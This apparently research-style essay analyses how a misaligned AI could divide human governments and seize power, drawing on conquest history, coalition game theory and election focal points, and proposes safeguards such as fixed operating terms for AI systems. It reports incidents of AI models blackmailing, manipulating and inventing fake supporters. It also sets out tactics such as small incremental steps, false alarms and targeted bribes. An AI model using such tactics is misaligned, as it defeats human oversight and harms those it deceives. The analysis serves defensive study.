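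The Europeans had some better weapons, but their enemies could and did kill them, and in several of Afonso's battles the other side had more cannons. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had at least eighty local warriors for every Spaniard. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' skill at diplomacy and strategy explains much of the success that their technology doesn't. They had experience of this kind of venture, which the people they met lacked, and an AI might get a similar advantage from greater intelligence.

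In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler offers people a better focal point than his rivals, wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle. Applied to AI, this suggests a war in which people who have AI advisers defeat people who don't, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

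The local peoples had their own aims, which this account can obscure. In the discussion of the talk, one reader drew on the history book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to point out that many indigenous peoples were hostile to one another and were looking for allies themselves, particularly against whichever local power was strongest. They saw the Spaniards as a useful addition to a conflict that was already going on.

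Some of Cortés's local allies did fairly well after the conquest, at least compared with their neighbours. The Tlaxcalans, whose city had sheltered him, enjoyed a favoured status. For regions that had already lost their independence to the Aztecs, one empire replaced another. The Spaniards didn't at first speak the local languages, so they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and it was a very long time before they ruled directly.

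Kokotajlo's main point still holds after the correction, but it implies something different about AI. An AI could exploit the rivalry between governments without fooling them. India's leaders might understand roughly what Agent-4 was and still decide that hosting it was better than relying on Washington. Telling them that the AI was using them might not change their minds, since they would be using it too, so they would need a better offer.

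Allies with aims of their own can also leave. Some of the cities that joined Cortés later abandoned him, and an AI that relied on governments would run the same risk until it could manage without them. The Spaniards needed local elites for generations, but an AI that could run ministries and weapons itself might stop needing governments much sooner. Its allies would be unwise to rely on its promises after that, given that the Spaniards eventually broke the treaties they had made with theirs.

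Several readers objected that such conquests needed prior disorder, and that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo initially added a caveat that his conclusions might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Afonso is his best evidence, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. But Afonso took ports rather than whole empires, so his case shows less than those of Cortés and Pizarro. All three men also profited from quarrels among the people they attacked, which is the kind of disorder that matters most here.

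Even if a takeover needs disorder, that may not offer much safety, because a capable AI could try to cause disorder or wait for people to cause it. Agent-4, for example, arrives during an arms race and deliberately makes things worse by helping criminals.

Kokotajlo's cases also have a selection problem, much like the one with opposition coalitions. When someone asked him about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and guessed that earlier attempts to conquer India had failed too. He reasonably points out that Cortés and Pizarro took the two biggest empires in the Americas, so he didn't pick them from a long list. Still, we can't infer from three successes how often a small force with good diplomacy wins. Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

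*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for superintelligence, also includes the Scramble for Africa, which fits the end of the scenario better than Cortés does. European states divided the continent by negotiating, much as the two misaligned AIs bargain with Elara-3, bypassing their hosts.

### What existing systems can do

The AIs in these stories are much better at politics than any system people have tested. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a smaller version of the threat, in which an AI manipulates employees of the company that built it to escape the company's control. The paper sorts manipulation into three types: changing a person's incentives through bribes or threats, persuasion, and deception. Agent-4's message to world leaders uses all three.

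Rivalry also matters inside a company. An AI could point to a competitor's progress and argue there is no time for safety checks, or gradually build a network of staff who defend it in good faith. Employees might never notice, because this kind of influence can look just like helpful advice.

Dassanayake and colleagues collected evidence that models could already do parts of this. GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64 percent of structured debates when it had a few demographic facts. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of simulations where it faced replacement.

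But they doubted that models could sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. Models struggled with long-term planning and competing objectives, and often with nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks. This last weakness would be a serious handicap for an AI trying to split an alliance, because it would have to track what each member suspected about the others. No one had tested whether a model could manipulate people to reach a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight.

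These limits describe the models of early 2025, and AI agents have since tried to manipulate people outside simulations. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent researched his background and published an article attacking his character. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), the agent accused him of prejudice that was hurting the project. The article was a clumsy attempt to turn a community against one of its members.

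A more elaborate case came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran cybersecurity tests on seven models that summer. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华社) reported in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that clearly went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents' targets included "real people and organizations", according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

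In the worst case, an agent tried to get a public software project to accept malicious code by inventing several people to pressure the real maintainer, who recognized the deception and refused. Fake supporters are a political tactic as well as a fraud, because they mislead people about what others support.

The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, and both companies replied that these conditions didn't reflect ordinary use. The agent chose a forbidden method, but it was working on a task that people had set, and there is no sign that it had a long-term goal of its own. The tests are better evidence of what models can now attempt than of what they would do if left alone.

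SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a group of risks that includes its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so the change is little evidence of whether its models could divide people.

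In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for or against public policies in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 percent of its replies still contained such tactics. One of the most common was "othering and maligning", which means casting some group as outsiders and speaking ill of it. A model can therefore use divisive language without being told to. However, more frequent manipulation didn't reliably change more minds.

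There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute has studied AI influence with more than 80,000 participants, and its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. But the International AI Safety Report, published earlier in 2026, found little evidence that AI-generated content was manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

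An AI could be good at one-to-one persuasion and still be bad at breaking up alliances. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six settings and found that a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. A developer therefore couldn't conclude from a sales test that a model would be safe as an adviser to rival governments.

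One of Zaman and colleagues' settings looks a little like an alliance. Six AI agents each receive 20 tokens a round and privately decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. They can send each other private messages and publicly accuse one another of freeloading, so one agent could set the others against each other. But the researchers measured how many tokens the agent under test kept for itself, not whether it did this. A closer test of the scenario would start with a group that was already cooperating and reward one agent for breaking it up.

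## Why do threatened groups stay divided when all would gain from uniting?

An AI could break up an alliance by paying one member to leave, but it might not need to, because groups with a common opponent often fail to unite even when nobody bribes them or stirs up a quarrel. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations, which call for different remedies.

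### Why fewer, larger blocs do better

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) modelled a conflict between two movements. They had in mind the AI industry and the people whose work it may automate. Illustrators were already losing income to image generators, while lawyers, who might be affected later, seemed reluctant to take the illustrators' cases.

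In the model, the resisters divide their strength into m equal parts. Their opponent has s times as much strength and divides it into n equal parts. The two sides fight one battle at a time, with one part from each side. The resisters win each battle with probability 1/(1 + x), where x = sm/n is the strength of one of the opponent's parts relative to one of theirs.

The whole conflict works like two gamblers betting one coin at a time until one of them has every coin. The resisters start with m coins and the opponent with n. The resisters' chance of winning everything is

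q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)),

or m/(m + n) when x = 1.

Suppose the opponent is a single body twice as strong as all the resisters together (n = 1, s = 2). If the resisters form one bloc, a single battle decides the outcome, and they win with probability 0.33. If they form two blocs, they can lose once and still recover, but their chance of winning each battle is only 0.2, and their overall chance falls to 0.24. With four blocs, the overall chance falls to 0.125.

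Splitting therefore gives the resisters more coins but worse odds on every bet. Park and Tegmark prove that when the opponent is strong enough, the worse odds matter more than the extra coins, so complete unity is best. Against a weak opponent, the extra coins can matter more. If the opponent had only a quarter of the resisters' strength, one bloc would win 80 percent of the time and two blocs 86 percent.

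The opponent's unity matters too. A single bloc facing an opponent twice as strong would win 52 percent of the time if that opponent had split into four. Park and Tegmark therefore see encouraging whistleblowers inside AI companies as a way for critics to divide those companies.

One of their historical examples is Operation Compass, a British offensive in North Africa during the Second World War. About 36,000 British troops attacked an Italian force of 150,000 and took 130,000 prisoners. The British could attack the Italian positions one at a time because the positions were too far apart to help each other, not because the Italians had fallen out with one another.

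### When a member will pay for unity

If unity improves everyone's chances, it may seem odd that anyone refuses it. But unity usually costs something. A party gives up its candidate, or a company gives up a product that its competitors still sell. Park and Tegmark assume that a larger bloc forms only if every member agrees, and that a member agrees if

(b/c) × 1/(e^r − 1) × (gain in q) ≥ 1.

Here c is the cost a member bears once, when the larger bloc forms, and b is the benefit it receives in every later period if the resisters win. The member's discount rate, r, measures how steeply it marks down later benefits, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Multiplying b by 1/(e^r − 1) gives the total value of the benefits from all later periods after marking them down. The gain in q is the increase in the chance of winning. The member compares the cost with the value of winning multiplied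 by the increase in the chance of winning that unity brings.

When s = 2, merging four blocs into one raises q from 0.125 to 0.33, a gain of about 0.21. A member will agree only if its discounted benefits are at least 4.8 times its cost. A yearly benefit worth a quarter of the cost is enough for a patient member with a discount rate of 0.05 a year, but it has to be more than eight times the cost for a very impatient one with a rate of 1.

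Members also have to act on a guess about how strong their opponent is. The table applies Park and Tegmark's formula to members deciding whether to merge four blocs into one against a single opponent.

| Strength members believe the opponent has (s) | Chance of winning as one bloc | Chance as four blocs | Discounted benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 80% | No benefit is enough |
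| 1 | 50% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 12.5% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.5% | 15 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.25% | 135 |

Members who believe that s = 100 could like and trust each other completely and know that unity would make them about four times as likely to win. They would still refuse to unite unless the discounted benefits were about 135 times the cost, because their chance of winning would still be tiny. Making people feel hopeless can therefore prevent unity without any quarrel. If s were really 2, an AI that convinced them it was 100 would make them require 28 times as much benefit before uniting.

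The same AI could also gain by looking harmless to another group. A group that believes s = 0.25 thinks it will probably win anyway and sees no point in giving anything up for an alliance. Since any member can refuse, a group that thinks the AI is weak and a group that thinks it is invincible could both block the same alliance.

Human governments seem likely to disagree about how strong an AI would be in a conflict. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people would find this unusually hard to judge, because a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory and there have been no earlier wars against AIs to learn from. Goldstein is writing about how humans and AIs might misjudge each other, but two human governments could easily reach different answers from the same poor evidence.

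### Five weaknesses

Park and Tegmark name five weaknesses that lead members to wait and see. Each makes the condition for uniting harder to meet.

- Myopia is a high discount rate. A myopic member cares much more about its well-being now than later.
- Naivety is a belief that b/c is low. A naive member underestimates how much the opponent's victory would hurt it, compared with the cost of helping others now.
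- Collaborationism is a belief that b is negative. A collaborationist expects to benefit if the opponent wins, so it would refuse unity even if unity were free.
- Defeatism is a belief that s is very high.
- Complacency is a belief that s is very low.

A member with one of these weaknesses may not be mistaken. A minister who will lose office next month has a reason to care less about the next decade, and an AI might really reward some of its helpers. Better information could cure naivety, defeatism and complacency, but it would do little to persuade the minister, who would need to give up less by uniting or benefit sooner.

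As evidence, Park and Tegmark collected remarks by prominent people in AI that would encourage these weaknesses in anyone who believed them. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which would encourage complacency. Rich Sutton, an adviser to Google DeepMind, called the succession to AI inevitable, which would encourage defeatism. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that such remarks don't prove that the speakers meant to divide anyone, and Ng and Sutton may have believed what they said.

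Their examples from other industries come closer to deliberate division. Packaging companies and their associates, including Coca-Cola, created Keep America Beautiful, a group that campaigned against litter. Its advertisements blamed waste on the people who dropped it. Some environmentalists joined the clean-up, while others thought it distracted people from the companies that made the packaging. The two sides really did disagree about priorities, and the campaign made that disagreement matter more.

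One success came in 2023, when American screenwriters won contractual protections against AI after a 146-day strike. Park and Tegmark credit this partly to the writers' sense of urgency, and think it helped the actors' union win its own deal. But they chose all these cases because they fit the model, so the cases illustrate it more than they test it.

### What the model leaves out

The blocs in the model are all the same size. Real opponents of an AI would differ in power, because only some of them would control the computers it ran on, and a count of blocs would not show this difference.

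The battles also come one after another, whereas governments could act on the same day and might get most of the advantage of unity without merging. And the formula counts each additional part as another chance to win. If luck alone decided each battle, the resisters could keep improving their odds just by splitting into more parts, which is hard to believe of any real movement.

AI companies are visible, have human employees and compete with each other, and their critics can sue them or vote for regulation. A misaligned AI may differ in all these ways. The condition for uniting applies to such an AI more readily than the battle formula does, because it assumes only that uniting requires some sacrifice and improves the chance of success.

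The model also leaves out the risk of acting alone. Its members bear the burden of uniting only if the larger bloc forms, but an officer thinking of defying Marcos had no such guarantee. The model may therefore make unity look easier than it is.

### Fear and temptation

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) examine this risk of acting alone and sort the ways of dividing people according to two standard games.

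A stag hunt is a coordination problem. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag goes home hungry if the other doesn't come, and fear of this keeps them from cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the obstacle is temptation, because each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. If they play repeatedly with no fixed end, they may still cooperate, since each can punish the other later for cheating now.

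Posner and colleagues then add a third party that isn't playing but would suffer if the players cooperated. It can sabotage their communications, bribe them or penalize them.

An AI's ability to keep governments divided would depend heavily on what each government wanted. If each would happily give up the AI as long as it knew the others would too, they would be in a stag hunt. The AI could then keep them divided just by making them doubt that the others would follow through, and the governments might only need a reliable way to reassure each other. If each would rather keep the AI while its rivals gave it up, reassurance would make cheating more tempting, and the governments would need some way to catch and punish cheats. An AI could try to persuade governments in the first situation that they were in the second.

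Dividing people isn't always harmful. Posner and colleagues include antitrust law among their applications, and the public gains when members of a price-fixing ring turn on each other. People might also divide AIs. Goldstein suggests building AI systems on very different designs, so that it would be harder for them to coordinate against humans.

### Separate offers

An AI can block a coalition with a bribe much smaller than the coalition's joint gain. Suppose that three groups would each gain 10 from stopping an AI, and that each must pay 2 to join an attempt that fails unless all three join. If they all join, each is 8 better off, for a joint gain of 24. The AI can prevent this by paying one group just over 8 to stay out. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, because the group that accepts is slightly better off than if all three had joined.

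The bribe only has to exceed what one group would gain from uniting, but it destroys what all of them would gain. If ten groups were all needed, their joint gain would be 80 and the bribe would still be just over 8. A bigger alliance is therefore easier to break if it needs every member.

Distrust lowers the bribe needed to keep a group out. A group that sees only an even chance of the other two joining expects to gain 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 from taking part, so a bribe just over 3 is enough. If it thinks the chance is below 20 percent, it will stay out without a bribe. An AI might not have to bribe anyone if it could start a convincing rumour that it already had.

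The other two groups could make a counteroffer. They stand to lose 16 between them, so they could pay the wavering group up to that amount to stay. The AI would then have to offer more than 24 to win that group over. But the two groups would first have to find out about the bribe and agree on how to split the payment, and each would prefer the other to pay.

They could also plan the attempt so that any two groups were enough, but a spare group protects them only if it would lose something by leaving. If everyone benefits from stopping the AI, a group that isn't needed can stay out, save its 2 and still collect its 10. The remaining two are then both needed, and the AI has to buy off only one of them.

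Plaintiffs suing the same defendant face the same problem. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyses a defendant who makes settlement offers to several plaintiffs when going to court has a fixed cost. The plaintiffs settle for less than the combined value of their claims, and they do even worse when there are more of them or when the defendant approaches them one by one. Payments among the plaintiffs can improve their joint result, much like the counter-offer above. An AI that could hold thousands of private conversations would be well placed to use the defendant's strategy, as it does in the scenario where a condemned AI approaches several dozen governments.

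A manipulative AI would also have to decide whom to favor. In *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts*, Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020) model a government that taxes several groups and fears only their capacity for violence. The government ranks the groups and taxes the stronger ones less, which makes it harder for its subjects to coordinate. An AI with the same problem would presumably make its best offers to the people who could switch it off.

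### Divide-and-rule

A ruler may be able to keep groups divided without paying either of them, because the prospect of payment is enough. In a 2004 theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, two groups of citizens have to cooperate to remove a ruler who is robbing them. If one group proposes this, the ruler taxes it severely and gives the proceeds to the other group, whose help the rebels need. Both groups can see this coming, so neither proposes anything. An outsider would see no bribes or punishments and might conclude that the ruler was popular. Cason and Mui (2012) recount in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* that the three economists used Mobutu, the former ruler of Congo, as an example of how such tactics let a ruler pursue ruinous policies without an effective challenge.

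An AI at the stage of influence couldn't copy Mobutu, because it has no way to take from one group and give to another. At the stage of dependence, it might do worse work for a government that proposed a shutdown and better work for that government's neighbour. Governments that expected this might never propose a shutdown.

Cason and Mui tested a related game on students at two universities. A leader could take 6 units from one of two players. Of these, 3 disappeared, 2 went to the leader and 1 went to the other player. The attempt failed only if both players paid to challenge it. The favoured player always lost money by challenging, so a purely selfish one would never do it.

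When the players changed groups every round and couldn't communicate, leaders took money 92.5 percent of the time in the later rounds. This fell to 75.3 percent when the two players could privately send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist. The favoured player's message mattered most. When that player didn't say they intended to resist, both players resisted at most 4 percent of the time. When both said they intended to, both resisted 48 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the version of the game.

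Keeping the same people together helped in some versions, but it also let leaders take revenge. Among the eight-round games that leaders went on to dominate, there were nine in which only the favoured player resisted in the first round. In eight of those, the leader made that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid which player had resisted, joint resistance in the later rounds rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Leaders did worst when groups stayed together for fifty rounds and the players could communicate, taking money less than 45 percent of the time.

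The stakes were small. Most students earned between 25 and 60 dollars, while a government would have much more to lose. Even so, some people turned down a profit to defend a stranger, so an AI couldn't assume that everyone it favoured would stay loyal. But the players had a private channel, and an AI that could read their messages would know whom to punish before anyone had resisted.

### Would anyone believe a growing AI?

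A promise about next year requires trust, unlike a bribe that arrives today. Goldstein uses a standard model of why wars happen to explain why an AI might struggle to make believable promises.

Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 1. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better under any division that gives each more than 0.4, so they should be able to settle.

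The trouble starts if one side is growing stronger. Suppose there is a new pot every year for eleven years, and a war would decide who owns them all but do lasting damage. Both sides prefer to share, because dividing every pot equally would give each 5.5 in total, while fighting in the first year would give each an expected 4.4.

But suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent after the first year. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from fighting, so it would no longer settle for half, and people could get at most 0.28 a year. Even if the AI gave them the entire first pot, they would end up with no more than 3.8, so they would do better to fight at once. A promise to keep sharing equally would suit both sides, but people couldn't rely on it because nothing would make the AI keep it once it was stronger.

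Goldstein expects this kind of growth because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help build their own successors. He cites research suggesting that rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps worry him more. Some agreements would themselves shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and allowing an AI to improve itself would weaken people.

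His paper is about peace between AIs and humanity as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to an AI's human allies. They could expect it to treat them as the Spaniards eventually treated theirs. A sensible government would therefore ignore promises about the distant future and ask for money, technology or protection in advance, which would limit what an AI could offer while it was still weak.

A government could side with an AI against a rival country even if it expected to have to deal with the AI later. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power. Any two can combine to remove the third, and they sometimes do so even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. For a government, siding with the AI would be a bad bet if the AI was gaining power faster than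 the government realised.

The same result is encouraging for an alliance against the AI, because governments could combine against something they all feared without liking each other or trusting each other forever. Enrile turned on Aquino soon after Marcos had gone.

Human promises can also become less reliable as power shifts, so governments in the Agent-4 scenario had reason to doubt the American offer. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities to make peace between humans and AIs easier. A cap that also covered the leading country's systems would make that country's promises to its allies more believable.

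## What could do for humans what an election does for an opposition?

Governments that feared the same AI might work together without liking one another, but each would have to decide when to act, and whoever acted first would take the greatest risk. Opposition parties can wait for an election, when everyone acts on the same day. People resisting an AI would need another signal to act.

### What an election supplies

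Most abuses of power affect people one at a time. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman may end up paying a larger bribe at the station, and hardly anyone will hear that he refused. An election, by contrast, gives the ruler's opponents across the country a clear thing to do on the same day. The count then shows publicly how many of them there are, and if the ruler steals the result, he clearly wrongs all of them at once.

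In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, so citizens must be ready to withdraw their support together if an official oversteps. Citizens find this hard to arrange because their situations differ, and a ruler can wrong one group while leaving another alone. It helps if the groups agree beforehand to treat an attack on either one's rights as an attack on both.

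In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) adds the role of a regular election schedule. He asks why citizens who can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to revolt don't use the same threat to demand honest government directly. He argues that they usually couldn't carry out a threat to revolt over dishonest government.

In the working-paper version, Fearon (2006) models a ruler who divides public money among many citizens each year and keeps the rest. Protesting is a burden, and the ruler falls only if enough people join in. If everyone can see what everyone else received, the threat of revolt can stop the ruler from cheating them. But if each citizen sees only his own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the citizens end up with nothing. Roughly, this is because the ruler can cheat a few people at a time, and no victim can tell how many others there are.

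An election calendar solves this problem because everyone can see whether the vote took place on the scheduled day. The result also pools what people privately know about how the ruler has treated them.

Elections also let citizens remove a ruler on weak evidence with less harm to themselves. Some years go badly even under an honest ruler. Without elections, citizens would have to revolt after every bad year, because otherwise a dishonest ruler could steal and blame bad luck. In a version of the model with a single group of citizens, the citizens lose c in each revolt, and a share α of years turn out well under an honest ruler. They would then lose an average of c(1 − α) a year to needless revolts. If c is 20 and one year in ten goes badly by chance, that comes to 2 a year. With elections, citizens can vote the ruler out and revolt only if the ruler refuses to leave.

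Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the idea of focal points, noticed that some lines are much easier to hold than others. In the Second World War, armies in Europe largely avoided using poison gas on the battlefield. Schelling argued that everyone could recognise "no gas" as a line, whereas a rule allowing a little gas would have led to arguments about how much was too much. A fixed election date is a similarly clear line.

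### Serbia, 2000

Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, could have stayed in office until July 2001 without facing the voters. Instead he called an election for 24 September 2000, expecting to win easily. Most of the opposition parties united behind Vojislav Koštunica. The official count put Koštunica ahead but just short of a majority, which meant a run-off on 8 October. His coalition's figures showed that he had won outright, so he refused to take part, and the opposition called for a blockade of the country.

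On 5 October an estimated 700,000 to a million people filled Belgrade, and protesters entered the parliament building. The army and police did not launch an armed attack on them. Milošević conceded the next day.

Milošević had survived months of street protests in the winter of 1996–97. In 2000 the protesters had a specific electoral fraud to reverse, and the approaching run-off gave them a reason to act quickly. They also had reason to expect others to join them, because the vote had just shown how many people wanted him gone.

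A stolen election doesn't always have this effect. Many have brought no large protests, and the protests in Belarus in March 2006 failed to overturn the result. The offence seems to matter most to people who already have grievances. In December 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped the Florida recount, settling the presidency, and nothing like the Belgrade protests followed. Americans may have trusted their institutions more than Serbs did. People who were content with an AI they used every day might give it the same benefit of the doubt.

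### Four substitutes

Weingast and Fearon wrote about governments, so applying their work to AI extends it. The table compares four possible substitutes for an election.

| | Known date | Clear act | Public measure of support | Unmistakable offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines agreed in advance | No | Only if the agreement names one | A list of signatories | Yes, if the line is sharp |
| A harmful incident | No | No | No | Only if the cause is clear |
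| A scheduled inspection or treaty review | Yes | Take part | Who takes part | Refusing to take part |
| A formal decision to shut a system down | Yes, if it sets a deadline | Switch it off | The vote, if there is one | Running it after the deadline |

A harmful incident can provoke outrage without any preparation, but unlike an election, it doesn't tell people what to do. After an AI caused a serious accident, one government might want to shut down every copy of it, another might want to repair it, and a third might blame the company that ran it. An incident would be more useful if governments had already agreed how to respond.

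Red lines can supply that agreement, but unlike an election, they have no set date, so no government would find out whether the others meant to react until the AI had already crossed one.

Like an election, an inspection has a set date, but the offence would usually be committed by people rather than by the AI. If a country turned inspectors away, everyone would know who had done it and when, but they would still know little about the AI. Governments can also refuse for reasons other than having something to hide. In the scenario about the condemned AI Agent-4, some governments rejected American inspections partly because they didn't want to depend on the United States.

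A formal shutdown decision comes closest to an election. The American president makes one in the same scenario, but some governments don't accept Washington's right to do so and run Agent-4 anyway. By Weingast's reasoning, governments would be more likely to obey such a decision if they had agreed beforehand to be bound by it.

An election's public measure of support is probably the hardest part to replace. A secret ballot counts people who would never dare to oppose a ruler openly, whereas a government that opposes an AI usually has to say so. Governments could instead make conditional pledges to switch off a system once a stated number of others had promised the same. Many treaties similarly take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Governments would risk little by pledging until the number was reached, and each could see from the running total how much support there was. But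 the AI could use the same information to choose which governments to approach before the next one signed.

### What governments and companies have promised

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it. It set a deadline but didn't oblige any government to act.

A year later, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. They wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a red line would then set the date for governments to meet. So far the institution is only an idea, and no American or Chinese leader signed the call.

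The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. In the text published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but they don't say when they would use them. The signatories set no deadlines and no common level of risk at which everyone must stop. They see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about serious incidents.

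The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing from both lists. An agreement without them leaves out governments and companies that could keep many of the most advanced systems running.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if AI helps to double the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amended securities filing but no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

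By Zinner's account, the policy's response is closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but the company says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is the same coordination problem that kept Marcos's opponents from uniting.

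The threshold would have been a poor focal point even with a stronger response attached. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The pace of research is hard to measure, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic was hiding anything. But rivals can't all act on the day the factor passes 2 if experts with access to the data disagree about whether it has.

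On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar appeal eleven weeks earlier, which had led to no new laws or real enforcement. Between the two appeals, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Company leaders can evidently call for limits at the same time, but it would be much harder for them to stop development together.

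### How an AI could keep the moment from coming

Milošević, like Marcos, called an early election because he expected to gain from it. Winning can discourage a ruler's rivals and make him look legitimate, but an AI would have no such reason to give people a date to organize around.

After crowds overturned fraudulent elections in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, rulers in the region may have concluded that it was safer to rig a vote before election day than at the last minute, according to The Monkey Cage's *Electoral Fraud* (2009). Fearon regards this kind of subtlety as the main weakness of elections. A ruler can ban one opponent, then pressure a newspaper, then fill the electoral commission with supporters, and no single step is a clear signal to revolt.

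An AI could also advance in small steps, for instance by taking on one responsibility at a time. Suppose ten governments could stop it if at least seven acted together, and each would act on a warning sign if it expected six others to. If each has a 70 percent chance of noticing a large step, a government that notices the step can be 73 percent confident that at least six of the other nine have noticed too. If a smaller step lowers each government's chance of noticing to 40 percent, that confidence falls to 10 percent.

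On average, four of the ten governments would still notice the smaller step, but each would probably keep quiet. The AI wouldn't have to hide its actions from every government, as long as each was unsure what the others had seen. The calculation assumes that governments notice the step independently and don't tell each other, so an AI using this tactic would benefit from keeping them on bad terms.

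A manipulative AI could also keep its harms ambiguous. A power cut can have many innocent causes, and two hostile governments might suspect each other of sabotage before they suspected an AI. Agent-4's secret help to criminals similarly obscures who is responsible.

A third tactic is to exhaust people with false alarms. Suppose that ignoring a real danger does a government ten times as much harm as pausing a system. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in ten is genuine. If the government gets two genuine alarms and eight false ones a year, it should pause every time. But if an AI causes thirty more false alarms, only two in forty are genuine, and the government would do better on average to ignore them all, including the two genuine ones.

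False alarms are risky for the AI because someone might trace them back to it, and because people who respond to a few may get better at responding. Small steps seem safer for the AI, since each one can be useful to the people who allow it.

### Setting the date in advance

People can set the dates and lines themselves instead of waiting for an AI to give them an opening. A constitution does this when it fixes the length of a president's term. The president's authority ends on a known day unless the voters renew it, so nobody has to prove that he has done anything wrong.

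Governments could give an AI system a fixed term as well. Permission to run it might expire after a year, and running it without a renewal would be a clear offence. The AI would gain less from acting in small steps, because reviewers could consider the whole year's changes together. They could also decline to renew a system they only suspected, which would be easier than an emergency shutdown for much the same reason that voting is easier than revolting.

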